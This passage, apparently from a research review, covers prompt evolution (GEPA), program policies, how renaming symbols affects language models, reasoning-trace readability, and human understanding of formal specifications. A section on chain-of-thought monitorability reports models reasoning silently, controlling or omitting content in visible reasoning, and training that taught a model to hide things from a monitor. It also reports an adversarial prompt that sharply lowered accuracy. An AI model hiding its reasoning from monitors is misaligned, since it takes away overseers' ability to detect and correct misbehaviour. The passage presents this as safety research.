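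5. Pick a prompt from the pool and repeat until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average score.

In the last step, GEPA maintains variety by keeping prompts that do best on at least one task, even if their average score is poor, because they may contain a lesson the others lack.

One system in the tests answered questions by searching for documents twice. Its original prompt only told it to write a second search query. The evolved prompt explained that the first search usually covers only one part of a question, and that the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the second query should name the region.

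The main comparison for GEPA was GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that generates several answers to each question and adjusts the model's weights to make the better-scoring ones more likely. Both methods started with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GRPO used 24,000 trial runs for each task.

| Task | Score before training | Score with GRPO | Score with GEPA | Trial runs used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
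| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against several documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without revealing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
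| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

According to the paper's summary, GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%, with up to 35 times fewer runs. The percentages are differences in points, and the largest in the table is 19. The 35-fold figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. But GRPO finished below the untrained model on that task, so the comparison is with a failed training run. Over all six tasks, GEPA used about a sixth as many runs as GRPO. That is still a large saving, especially as most of GEPA's runs went to choosing between prompts rather than learning.

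GRPO did clearly better on AIME. This makes sense if instructions convey facts about a task well, such as what a second search is for, but are less effective at teaching a skill like solving hard mathematics problems.

Written lessons can also be transferred to another model, while changes to a model's weights generally can't. Agrawal and colleagues took the prompts that GEPA had developed for Qwen3 8B and gave them to GPT-4.1 Mini, whose average score rose by 9 points without further training.

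It's hard to tell how much of GEPA's advantage comes from using language. GEPA had access to error messages and missed requirements, while GRPO received only scores, so the two methods differed in how much information they received as well as in how they stored it. The search strategy mattered too. GEPA raised the average score on four of the tasks by 12.4 points, but by only 6.1 when it always revised the best prompt so far. TextGrad also uses written feedback, but on GPT-4.1 Mini it averaged 59.1, barely above the 58.7 for MIPROv2, which relies mainly on scores.

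These results also depend on the model's pretraining. GEPA could use concepts the model had already learned, such as what a parish or a region is. GRPO started with the same model, but a score gives it little opportunity to apply such knowledge to its mistakes. A system without a pretrained language model couldn't use GEPA, so the results don't show that symbols would speed up learning from scratch.

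What a system has learned can be fragile when stored as instructions. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking additions that lower performance. A prompt with a few stray facts about honey, rivers and dolphins reduced GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied a placeholder from the instructions instead of filling in its answer.

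### Combining written lessons with weight updates

If prompts are better for facts about a task and weights are better for skills, it makes sense to train both. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) alternates between them. GEPA first evolves four or eight prompts for the current model. Reinforcement learning then updates the model's weights six times while the model uses those prompts, and the cycle repeats.

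The combination needed a third as many training steps to match the best score of reinforcement learning alone when the model predicted program outputs or checked difficult claims, and about 70% as many in mathematics. It also seemed likely to reach higher final scores in all three areas, with estimated maximums of 47.4% against 43.0% for program outputs, 49.2% against 46.4% for mathematics, and 25.0% against 17.3% for claims.

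These savings are much smaller than a factor of 35. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because these savings come from different tasks and count training steps instead of trial runs, and each cycle also needs GEPA's own runs. But reinforcement learning improved the models considerably in these experiments, so the combination was compared with a much stronger baseline than GEPA was on IFBench. The smallest saving was again in mathematics.

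The larger benefit may come when the model later has to learn something else. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on checking claims, then on program outputs, then on physics. In the second stage, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy by only 2.6 points, while the combined method raised it by 21.3. They attribute this to the prompts holding much of what is specific to a task, so that the weights change less and the model can still learn. In support of this, the combined method kept models closer to their original behaviour at the same accuracy.

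### How much the details help

*Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (R2PO; Abu Hara, Murarri and Zito, 2026) comes closer to isolating the value of detailed feedback. The method uses a language model to set the numbers in small controllers, such as one that balances a pole on a moving cart. The model first proposes numbers based on earlier scores. In a second call, it receives a record of what the controller did and suggests a correction. The system keeps whichever version scores higher.

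R2PO came close to a perfect score on the pole-balancing task after about 500 episodes, whereas an earlier method that gave a language model only the scores took about 4,000. Making twice as many proposals didn't produce the same gains. A version with a detailed prompt but no record of behaviour scored lower than R2PO in all ten test environments, averaging 127 against 756 in one of them. That version also lacked the second call and the choice between two candidates, so the missing record may not explain the whole gap. The model in R2PO read a record of states, actions and rewards, so its advantage came from detail rather than from a vocabulary of human concepts.

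More detail can also mislead the model. When the researchers showed it the best, worst and median attempts together, it tended to fix the worst one even when the controller already worked well. This accounted for 76.6% of the cases in which a revision lowered the pole-balancing score. Showing only the median attempt, with overall statistics, reduced the problem.

A lesson saves the most experience if it also applies to tasks the agent hasn't tried. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026), a small language model read three or five attempts at a type of task and wrote instructions for new tasks of the same type. On a household task that involved cooling an object and putting it away, the agent succeeded 13% of the time with the original instructions, 42% with the best instructions from an untrained writer, and 49% after reinforcement learning had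 taught the writer to produce more useful instructions.

The gain over the original instructions is probably overstated, because the researchers wrote ten prompts in each run and reported the best one's score on the same tasks they used to choose it. The comparison between trained and untrained writers is fairer, since both had this advantage. Training helped on most of the new types of task, but the skill transferred unevenly to a different environment. A writer trained on grid worlds with five attempts at a time beat the untrained one on four of six household tasks, while one trained with three attempts did worse on all six.

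### Policies and world models as programs

A language model can write a program that makes the decisions instead of writing advice for itself. If experience shows that unlocking fails without the key, one new condition in the program applies to every door, whereas a neural network might need many examples to learn the same thing. A program can also serve as a *world model*, which predicts what each action will do so that the agent can plan without trying everything. One line stating that "unlock" opens a door only when the agent holds the key would cover situations the agent has never seen, but a mistake in that line would also affect the predictions in all of them.

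*PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to competitive games. A language model writes Python code to control a simulated sumo wrestler, which loses if it touches the edge of the ring. The code plays against earlier programs, a language model reads the match records to look for weaknesses, and another language model call revises the code. A program joins the permanent pool of opponents once it wins more than 60% of its matches.

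The paper reports stronger play and better sample efficiency than other prompting-based methods. This comparison doesn't show how many fewer trial runs a program needs than a neural network, although the paper presents the approach as a way to avoid the millions of runs that neural networks need in such games.

The program also starts with a lot of help. Its input is a grid in which each colour already has a number, so it doesn't have to recognise anything in an image. The instructions explain what each number means, how fast the wrestler slows down and how it gets tired, and they can include advice on strategy. An agent learning from pixels and rewards would have to discover all of this. A fairer comparison would give a neural network the same inputs and account for the effort of writing the description.

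Lv and colleagues describe several problems with the method. The generated code often contains errors, such as undefined variables, that a separate step has to repair before the code can run. A revision can make a working policy worse, either because the model misdiagnoses the problem or because the recorded matches are unrepresentative. Full match records are too long for the model to process well, so the system merges similar entries, which risks losing the moment that decided the match.

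## Must the symbols that help a machine be readable by people?

Suppose a system uses the rule that unlocking a door requires the key, and we replace "key" with "x17" wherever it occurs. If the system does just as well afterwards, the benefit came only from the structure of the rule. If it does worse, it was also relying on the word.

A classical planner passes this renaming test. The program takes the preconditions and effects of every action and searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. To check whether the agent can unlock the door, it looks for the precondition's symbol in the description of the current situation, and "x17" matches "x17" as well as "key" matches "key". More formally, let σ be a one-to-one renaming of the symbols in a task *T*. The actions *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>n</sub> solve *T* exactly when σ(*a*<sub>1</sub>), …, σ(*a*<sub>n</sub>) solve σ(*T*).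 A planner that only compares symbols will therefore find the same plan under new names, unless it does something like breaking ties alphabetically. Reward machines pass the test for the same reason.

A language model has no such guarantee, because it learned from human writing, in which "unlock" often appears near "key" and hardly ever near "x17".

### Planning with meaningless names

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran the test on 360 new planning tasks from eight domains, including stacking blocks and delivering packages. They replaced the name of every action, property and object with a random string, and used a separate program to check each plan.

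| System | Tasks solved with meaningful names | Tasks solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Every language model in the table did worse without meaningful names, but the stronger ones declined much less. GPT-4.1 could no longer do any of the tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance fell by about 6%. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more reasoning on the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). Some of the extra length may come from copying random strings, which usually take more tokens than ordinary words.

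A model might also work out what the puzzle is and remember how people solve it. In its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone, including the box-pushing game Sokoban. Recognition doesn't seem to explain its success, because it solved seven fewer tasks both in the four domains it recognised and in the four it didn't.

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) gradually renamed the properties in a block-stacking task. As the share of renamed properties rose from none to all, the proportion of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more actions that were malformed or impossible in the current situation.

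Some evidence suggests that readable names can make a machine perform worse. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) describes language models that write a program to solve planning tasks, instead of writing each plan themselves. In several settings, the programs solved more tasks when the models had seen only names like "p1" rather than familiar words. The paper gives no firm explanation, but a familiar word may suggest things that the formal rules don't contain. For instance, a model given the word "key" might write code for a key that fits only one door, when in the task any key opens any door.

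### Variable names in code

Programs also suit the renaming test, because a computer runs a program the same way whatever its variables are called. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, had language models predict the output of programs. When the researchers removed the meaningful names, first-attempt accuracy fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval, a collection of realistic software components, and from 85.4% to 71.2% on LiveCodeBench, a set of solutions to programming competition problems.

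The LiveCodeBench result is odd, because competition programmers mostly use one- or two-letter names, which have little meaning to lose. Le and colleagues suggest that names help models recall similar code from their training data. If so, the original names help partly because they are familiar, and a name could be familiar to a model without being informative to a person.

Names matter more when the task is to say what a program is for. GPT-4o's summaries of ClassEval components scored 87.3 out of 100 with the original names and 58.7 without them, though on competition code its score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. When the names were removed from a Minesweeper program, GPT-4o described updates to a grid line by line instead of describing the game. The large drop on ClassEval isn't necessarily a fault in the model, because the names contained information about the programs' purpose, and a person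 would probably also have trouble recognising Minesweeper without them.

Misleading names in code hurt a model's understanding more than meaningless ones. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) compared original names, placeholders such as "var0", and names from an unrelated program. When GPT-4o-mini judged whether a description matched a piece of code, its accuracy was 88.3% with the original names, 79.7% with placeholders and 67.9% with the misleading names. In another test, it chose between the correct description and a description of the program that had supplied the misleading names. Its accuracy was 99.0% with either the original names or placeholders, but 76.1% with the misleading names.

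The effect largely disappears when the answer is easy to find in the code itself. Shen and colleagues picked 317 variables whose type (number, text, list and so on) was clear from the surrounding lines. Renaming the variables made no significant difference in any of three models. In code completion, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored slightly higher with placeholders (89.4%) than with the original names (86.2%), though misleading names reduced its score to 57.5%.

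These are mostly older models, and the planning results suggest that newer ones depend less on names. But misleading names can still cause trouble. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed deliberately scrambled code. Shen and colleagues cite research in which misleading cues in code gave human programmers false first impressions too.

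A model's sensitivity to names depends on its type and training. In *Generating Planning Feedback for Open-Ended Programming Exercises with LLMs* (2025), obscure variable names reduced the score of a method using the older model CodeBERT by about 20%, but made no significant difference to GPT-4o. An earlier study, *Embedding Java Classes with code2vec* (2020), compared two versions of a small model that predicts what a piece of code does. The version trained on ordinary code got much worse when the researchers hid the variable names, while the version trained without meaningful names did about equally well either way. So a machine needs the kind of names it trained on, whether or not people can read them. For a language model, those are mostly names that people chose for other people.

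### Giving names to a machine's own functions

In these experiments people had chosen the original names. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, tested what happens when a system builds its own symbols and then gives them readable names. LILO solves small programming tasks and collects useful pieces of code in a library:

1. A language model writes programs for tasks described in English, such as replacing every vowel in a word.
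2. A compression program called Stitch finds fragments that keep recurring in the solutions and turns each into a reusable function with a name like "fn_42".
3. A language model looks at examples of each function in use, and writes a readable name and a short description for it.

For example, Stitch found that many solutions contained a pattern matching "a", "e", "i", "o" or "u". The pattern was first named "fn_42" and then renamed "vowel_regex". A function for replacing consonants could then refer to anything that was "not vowel_regex".

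The table gives the average percentage of test tasks that the language model solved over three runs.

| Library available to the language model | Editing text | Answering questions about scenes | Drawing shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 88.7% | 32.1% |
| Functions with names like "fn_42" | 53.2% | 85.8% | 21.0% |
| The same kind of functions with readable names and descriptions | 62.9% | 88.0% | 21.0% |

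Adding the anonymous functions made the language model worse at all three kinds of task. Its average score fell most on text editing, by 22.9 percentage points. (The paper gives 30.6, which is the difference between the best runs.) Readable names and descriptions recovered 9.7 of the 22.9 points and most of the small loss on scenes, but nothing on drawing. Even with them, the model did no better on average than with no library.

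The names therefore helped mainly by undoing harm the library had caused. They were also sometimes wrong. One drawing function, for example, was described as doubling a length that stayed the same, and Grand and colleagues think such mistakes may explain the poor results on drawing. Those results also varied a lot between runs, so a real benefit or harm could easily have gone unnoticed.

The library was much more useful to a search procedure that tries combinations of functions and doesn't use language. When Grand and colleagues gave this procedure only the basic operations, it solved 22.0% of the text-editing tasks, 29.1% of the scene tasks and 0.9% of the drawing tasks. With a library of unnamed functions, it solved 50.7%, 93.9% and 30.6%. Names can't have contributed to these gains, because the procedure never reads them. The functions' structure alone was enough to help the search, but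 the same functions hindered a language model until another language model explained what they were for.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about readability. The names came with descriptions, so it's unclear how much the names helped on their own. Grand and colleagues also used Codex, a language model that is now very old, to write the programs. A current model might work out what "fn_42" does from its code.

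### Reasoning that people find hard to read

If readable names help language models, readable reasoning might be expected to help them too. The experiment by Bhambri and colleagues, in which raw traces from DeepSeek-R1 were the best training material for three of four small models, suggests otherwise. They used 3,798 training questions about overlapping events, and paired the answers with one of four kinds of text:

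- R1's own reasoning
- summaries of that reasoning in under 100 words
- explanations of R1's answers, which another model wrote afterwards
- short derivations, written by an algorithm, that stated the type of overlap and the relevant fact correctly

Each kind of text had its own group of 25 raters, who looked at five examples and gave scores from 1 to 5. The papers label the scores below as medians, but the decimals suggest they are averages.

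| Statement or question | R1's reasoning | Summaries | Explanations | Correct derivations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I could follow each step" | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| The reasoning explained the model's conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| How hard did you have to work? | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |

The correct derivations scored best on most measures, though people reported slightly less effort with the summaries and explanations. But the correct derivations also produced the least accurate models of the four.

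A companion paper, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), examines whether the text has to be true. The algorithm also wrote incorrect derivations, which gave the wrong type of question and an irrelevant fact, followed by the correct answer. The table compares models trained on incorrect derivations, correct derivations or answers alone. The three question sets cover overlapping events (CoTemp), real search queries (MARCO) and short reasoning puzzles (bAbI).

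| Question set and model | Answers alone | Correct derivations | Incorrect derivations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

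Training on incorrect derivations beat training on answers alone in three of the seven comparisons, and beat training on correct derivations in three. In one CoTemp example, the question was where a man worked while he was also employed at a university in 1965 and 1966. After training on incorrect derivations, the smaller Llama model wrote that the relevant fact was a job at an air force college in 1959. It then gave the right answer, a museum where he worked from 1964 to 1975, so the text would have badly misled anyone who read it as an explanation.

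The results are more mixed than the paper's emphasis suggests. Correct derivations did better than incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons, including the one with the largest model. The researchers also tested whether the correctness of a model's derivation was related to the correctness of its answer. They found no significant relationship in two models and concluded that derivation and answer correctness were independent, but that conclusion is too strong. In one of the models, chance alone would produce a relationship at least as strong as the observed one only about 9% of the time, so a weak link is quite possible.

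The first experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of readability. R1's reasoning was harder to read than the correct derivations, but it was also much longer and contained different information. In one example in the companion paper, the R1-style text has about 320 words and compares the dates of several jobs before choosing one. The correct derivation has about 40 words and states the relevant fact without comparing any dates. A small model may learn more from seeing the comparisons, even if people find them tedious. A more informative test would make R1's reasoning unreadable by renaming its words one-to-one, so that only readability changed.

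The study is also limited because people rated texts from only one set of questions, and all the models were small, with at most 8 billion adjustable numbers. Bhambri and colleagues note that correct step-by-step derivations are hard to generate automatically in mathematics and programming, so the result may not carry over to the tasks where written reasoning matters most. The raters reported how well they thought they understood, which isn't the same as being able to predict or correct what a model does.

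Even so, the experiments support the finding from the maze studies that a model can benefit from text whose ordinary meaning is false. This conflicts less with the naming experiments than it seems to, because a model given a name in a prompt has to rely on its earlier training, which included far more about "vowel" than about "fn_42". Fine-tuning on thousands of examples can give familiar words a new use, including turning a whole sentence into filler before the answer. The result resembles leakage in a concept bottleneck model, but is more extreme.

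### Is visible reasoning still a dependable interface?

The small models above learned their reasoning style from a few thousand examples. Large commercial models also write reasoning before they act, and their developers use that reasoning to oversee them. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this a new opportunity for safety, because a monitor can read the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They also warned that the opportunity might be fragile.

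Visible reasoning should be most dependable on problems that a model can't solve without it. If a model can't multiply two long numbers without writing down the intermediate results, those results have to be somewhere in the text. But if it can do the multiplication internally, the text could contain anything. Models now need visible reasoning for fewer problems.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. One test measured how difficult a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out its working.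 According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models.

GPT-6 Astra's visible reasoning may still be useful, because a model that can solve a problem silently may still write down how it did so, and many tasks take people much longer than 40 minutes. But readers can't assume that the working is in the text just because a problem would take a person 30 minutes. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers had already raised this concern in September, when they said that the model did less of its reasoning in visible text.

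OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that the trend will be hard to avoid. The researchers found that models get better at reasoning without visible text when their initial training makes them better at predicting text in general, and that some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Developers pursue both for other reasons, so silent reasoning improves as a by-product. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with text prediction and calls on all the leading developers to publish how their own models compare.

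Text can also become less dependable because a model can control what it writes. In March 2026 OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were poor at this, and presented the weakness as reassuring. By November, OpenAI's researchers had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. In AISI's newer tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving certain things out of their reasoning when told to, but they still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave things out in normal use.

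### Reasoning and communicating without words

Written reasoning is a rather narrow channel for information. Each time a language model writes a token, it reduces a large internal state to one choice from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one choice carries at most about 17 bits, because 2<sup>17</sup> is roughly 131,000. An internal state of 4,000 numbers with 16 bits each could hold up to 64,000 bits. A network surely uses only part of that capacity, but the difference is a reason developers might want models to reason without words.

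A model can do more computation without producing more text for people to read. One way is to feed its internal state back into the network as its next input, instead of converting it to a token first. The model can then consider several possible answers at once without having to write one down. Another way is to pass the state through the same layers several times before each token, in what researchers call a looped transformer. draganover cites press reports that GPT-6 Astra works this way.

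Two models could also communicate in numerical states if they were copies of the same network. Different networks represent things differently, so they would need something to translate between their states. English has an advantage here even when no person is involved. The prompts that GEPA evolved for one model also improved another, because both had learned from human text. Machines may therefore keep using readable symbols with each other because separately trained models already share that vocabulary.

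No such reason applies inside a single model, so developers who want its reasoning to stay readable will probably have to train for it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes one way to do this. The method rewards a model for writing reasoning that has high mutual information with its output, so that the reasoning is a good guide to what the model will produce. It improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because earlier training had compressed it or had taught the model to hide things from a monitor. It also made reasoning more relevant to the final answer in models that had not been degraded beforehand.

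This is encouraging, since it suggests that the decline is partly due to training choices. But mutual information doesn't depend on readability. Suppose a model wrote "x17" whenever it was about to unlock a door and "x18" whenever it was about to walk away. Its reasoning would predict its actions perfectly, and an automatic monitor could learn the code from examples, but a person reading it would learn nothing. Models that start out writing English may well keep doing so under this kind of training, but developers who want to be sure will have to reward readability as well.

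## Do people understand what a symbolic interface tells them?

People can know every word in a statement and still be wrong about what follows from it. In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning, the last of which takes this into account. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, describe them as follows:

- *Weak*: the system's predictions improve as it receives more data.
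- *Strong*: the system also expresses what it has learned in symbols.
- *Ultra-strong*: people who study those symbols perform better than they would after studying the data alone.

A system that learns accurate decision trees meets the strong criterion automatically, but only an experiment with people can show whether it meets the ultra-strong one.

### Learning a rule from a machine

Muggleton and colleagues ran what they describe as the first successful experiment of this kind. They used inductive logic programming, in which a program searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. They asked 43 cognitive science students to work out which pairs of substances in an invented chemistry were "exothermic". The hidden rule had the same structure as the rule for "grandparent", with unfamiliar relations in place of "mother" and "father".

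One group of 22 students first studied examples, tried to write down the rule, and took a seven-question test. Only one found the correct rule, and the others averaged 1.76 correct answers. They then saw the rules that a system called Metagol had learned from the same examples, and averaged 5.24 on an equivalent test. The remaining 21 students saw Metagol's rules without trying the examples first, and averaged 4.33. This second group had no earlier test to practise on, so practice doesn't explain why they did much better than people who had only the examples.

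The score of 1.76 is suspiciously low, because five of the seven questions had yes/no answers and guessing at random would have earned 2.5 points on average on those alone. Many students presumably answered "don't know", in which case part of the improvement came from having some basis for an answer. All the students knew Prolog, the programming language of the rules. The experiment shows that a machine's rules can teach people a concept they couldn't find for themselves, but it tested only one concept, with unusually well-prepared readers.

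Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, express the benefit of an explanation as a difference:

*E*<sub>ex</sub> = τ<sub>ex</sub> − τ<sub>h</sub>

Here τ<sub>ex</sub> is the average performance of people who study the machine's explanation, and τ<sub>h</sub> is the average for people who learn without it. A system can be ultra-strong only if the difference, τ<sub>ex</sub> − τ<sub>h</sub>, is reliably above zero. A negative difference means the explanation did harm.

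*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, a 2021 paper by Ai and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, found that explanations in words and pictures taught people a winning strategy for a game called the Island Game. It also found that explanations became counterproductive when they were so complex that understanding them took more mental effort than solving the problem unaided. For example, a player who can already see the winning move may lose track of it while working through three rules about board positions.

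The 2025 experiment tested whether language models could write the explanations, which experts had previously written by hand. The task was to choose the first test for finding a faulty gate in an electrical circuit. The best test splits the gates that might be faulty as evenly as possible. With eight such gates, a test that splits them four and four provides 1 bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven provides only 0.54. Participants scored more points for choosing more informative tests.

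A logic-programming system learned this strategy as a program. Several language models translated the program into prose, and other models graded these explanations. The researchers then chose from the top-graded quarter, but had to reject some high-scoring explanations because they ignored the structure of the circuit.

The researchers analysed the answers of 144 people. Forty learned from practice problems with feedback, 62 also received the generated explanations, and 42 received short explanations by experts. The groups' scores did not differ significantly on circuit problems, or on similar problems about blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list. Among the 56 people who did well on their first question, the experts' explanations raised circuit scores by about one standard deviation, while the generated ones made no detectable difference. Because this subgroup analysis was exploratory,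 it is only tentative evidence that shorter explanations work better.

The grades were clearly a poor guide to whether an explanation helps people learn. The language models rated the generated explanations above the hand-written templates from earlier experiments, even though those templates had helped people learn. The grading criteria included depth and level of detail, but did not penalise an explanation for being harder than the task. Newer models may write better explanations than the ones in this study, but developers couldn't tell that from grades like these.

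### Approving a formal specification

The chemistry students had to apply a rule to one case at a time. Someone who approves a robot's formal specification has to consider everything the specification allows. Signal temporal logic, or STL, is a language for such specifications. It describes how measured quantities may change over time, using operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually") with time limits. Suppose a robot has 30 steps to reach a flag, and loses if it ever comes within one square of a red player. A specification for it might be:

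G<sub>[0,20]</sub>(distance to red > 1) ∧ F<sub>[0,30]</sub>(at the flag)

In words, the robot must stay more than one square away from the red player for the first 20 steps, and must be at the flag at some point in the first 30. Many winning plans satisfy this, but so does a plan in which the robot bumps into the red player at step 25 and then continues to the flag. A reader who imagines a sensible robot will probably overlook that possibility.

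Published formulas are often harder to read. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) quotes one as a simple case. It can be satisfied in two ways. In the first, *z* stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491 and *v*<sub>y</sub> stays at 3.31 or more from 473 to 490. In the second, *z* is 1.69 or more at some point from 470 to 491 and *y* is below 10.54 at some point from 473 to 491.

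Siu and colleagues tested how well people could validate specifications for a simulated game of capture the flag. Each of their 62 participants judged 30 specifications, choosing one of three answers: every permitted plan wins, some permitted plan loses, or no plan can satisfy the specification. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They received instructions and practice questions beforehand and earned money for correct answers.

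Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would have scored about 33%, but always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

Participants approved specifications more often than not, both when they were valid and when they allowed a loss. Wrongly approving a specification is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, since it means approving a robot that can fail. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

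Presenting the formulas as text or trees made no significant difference to accuracy, although people tended to prefer the text. Unfamiliar notation therefore can't have been the only problem. Familiarity with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, helped somewhat, but the 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Among all participants, confidence was only about a tenth of a standard deviation higher for correct answers.

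The researchers also surveyed papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic along with words like "interpretable". They found 25 that claimed people could understand temporal logic specifications. Three cited social science research in support, and none of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's authors.

These results don't show how well a trained safety engineer would do with a real robot. The participants were new to the task, and a mistake cost them less than a dollar. On the other hand, the specifications had at most 49 symbols, and Siu and colleagues point out that all but the simplest robots need more complicated rules.

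### Practice and feedback

A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether making people work through examples would improve their judgement. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. Two of the groups had to support each answer by drawing routes for the robot. They had to draw three winning routes that obeyed the specification to answer "valid", or one losing route that obeyed it to answer "invalid". For one of these groups, software checked whether each route obeyed the specification.

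| Condition | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Had to draw routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Had to draw routes, which software checked | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups scored above the 50% expected from guessing, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier 45%, because participants in that study chose from three answers. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. It also lasted only one session, and research on this style of teaching mostly finds strong effects over a semester or more.

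The exercise may have encouraged people to approve invalid specifications, the error it was meant to prevent. A specification is unsafe if it allows even one losing route, so finding three winning routes doesn't prove that it is safe. When a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn routes that obeyed it. They apparently understood the rules well enough to follow them, but approved the specification after finding three ways to win. The software showed them whether a route was allowed, but not whether they had missed a losing one.

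One participant found a better approach by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught. If it couldn't get caught, the only remaining question was whether it could fail to arrive in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest that training people to look for such failures might help, and that auditors or lawyers might be better at it than logicians.

### Errors that survive training

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied people who had already learned linear temporal logic (LTL), a related language without numerical time limits. The idea came from a research talk in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL and an audience with some knowledge of the subject didn't notice. The table shows how often participants mistranslated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

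| Participants | Wrong when reading formulas | Wrong when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students on a logic course, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students on the same course, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Many errors came from habits of ordinary language. In English, "the door stays locked until the agent has the key" can be true even if the agent never gets the key. In LTL, "locked until key" is false in that case, because "until" requires the second event to happen. About half of the 2021 students got this wrong when reading formulas.

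The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always". The formula "if the agent is at the door, it has the key" applies only to the first moment unless an "always" operator comes before it. In English the sentence would normally be a general rule, so people forgot to write "always" and also assumed it when reading formulas that lacked it. A robot that obeyed a formula without "always" could break the intended rule from its second step onwards, and software that checked the robot against the formula would report no problem.

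Translating formulas into English may therefore hide a misunderstanding instead of correcting it. Greenman and colleagues point out that a student could translate "red until green" as "red is on until green is on" whatever the student believed the formula meant. They also asked whether particular sequences of events satisfied a formula, which exposed misunderstandings that the translations had hidden.

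### Leaving out irrelevant details

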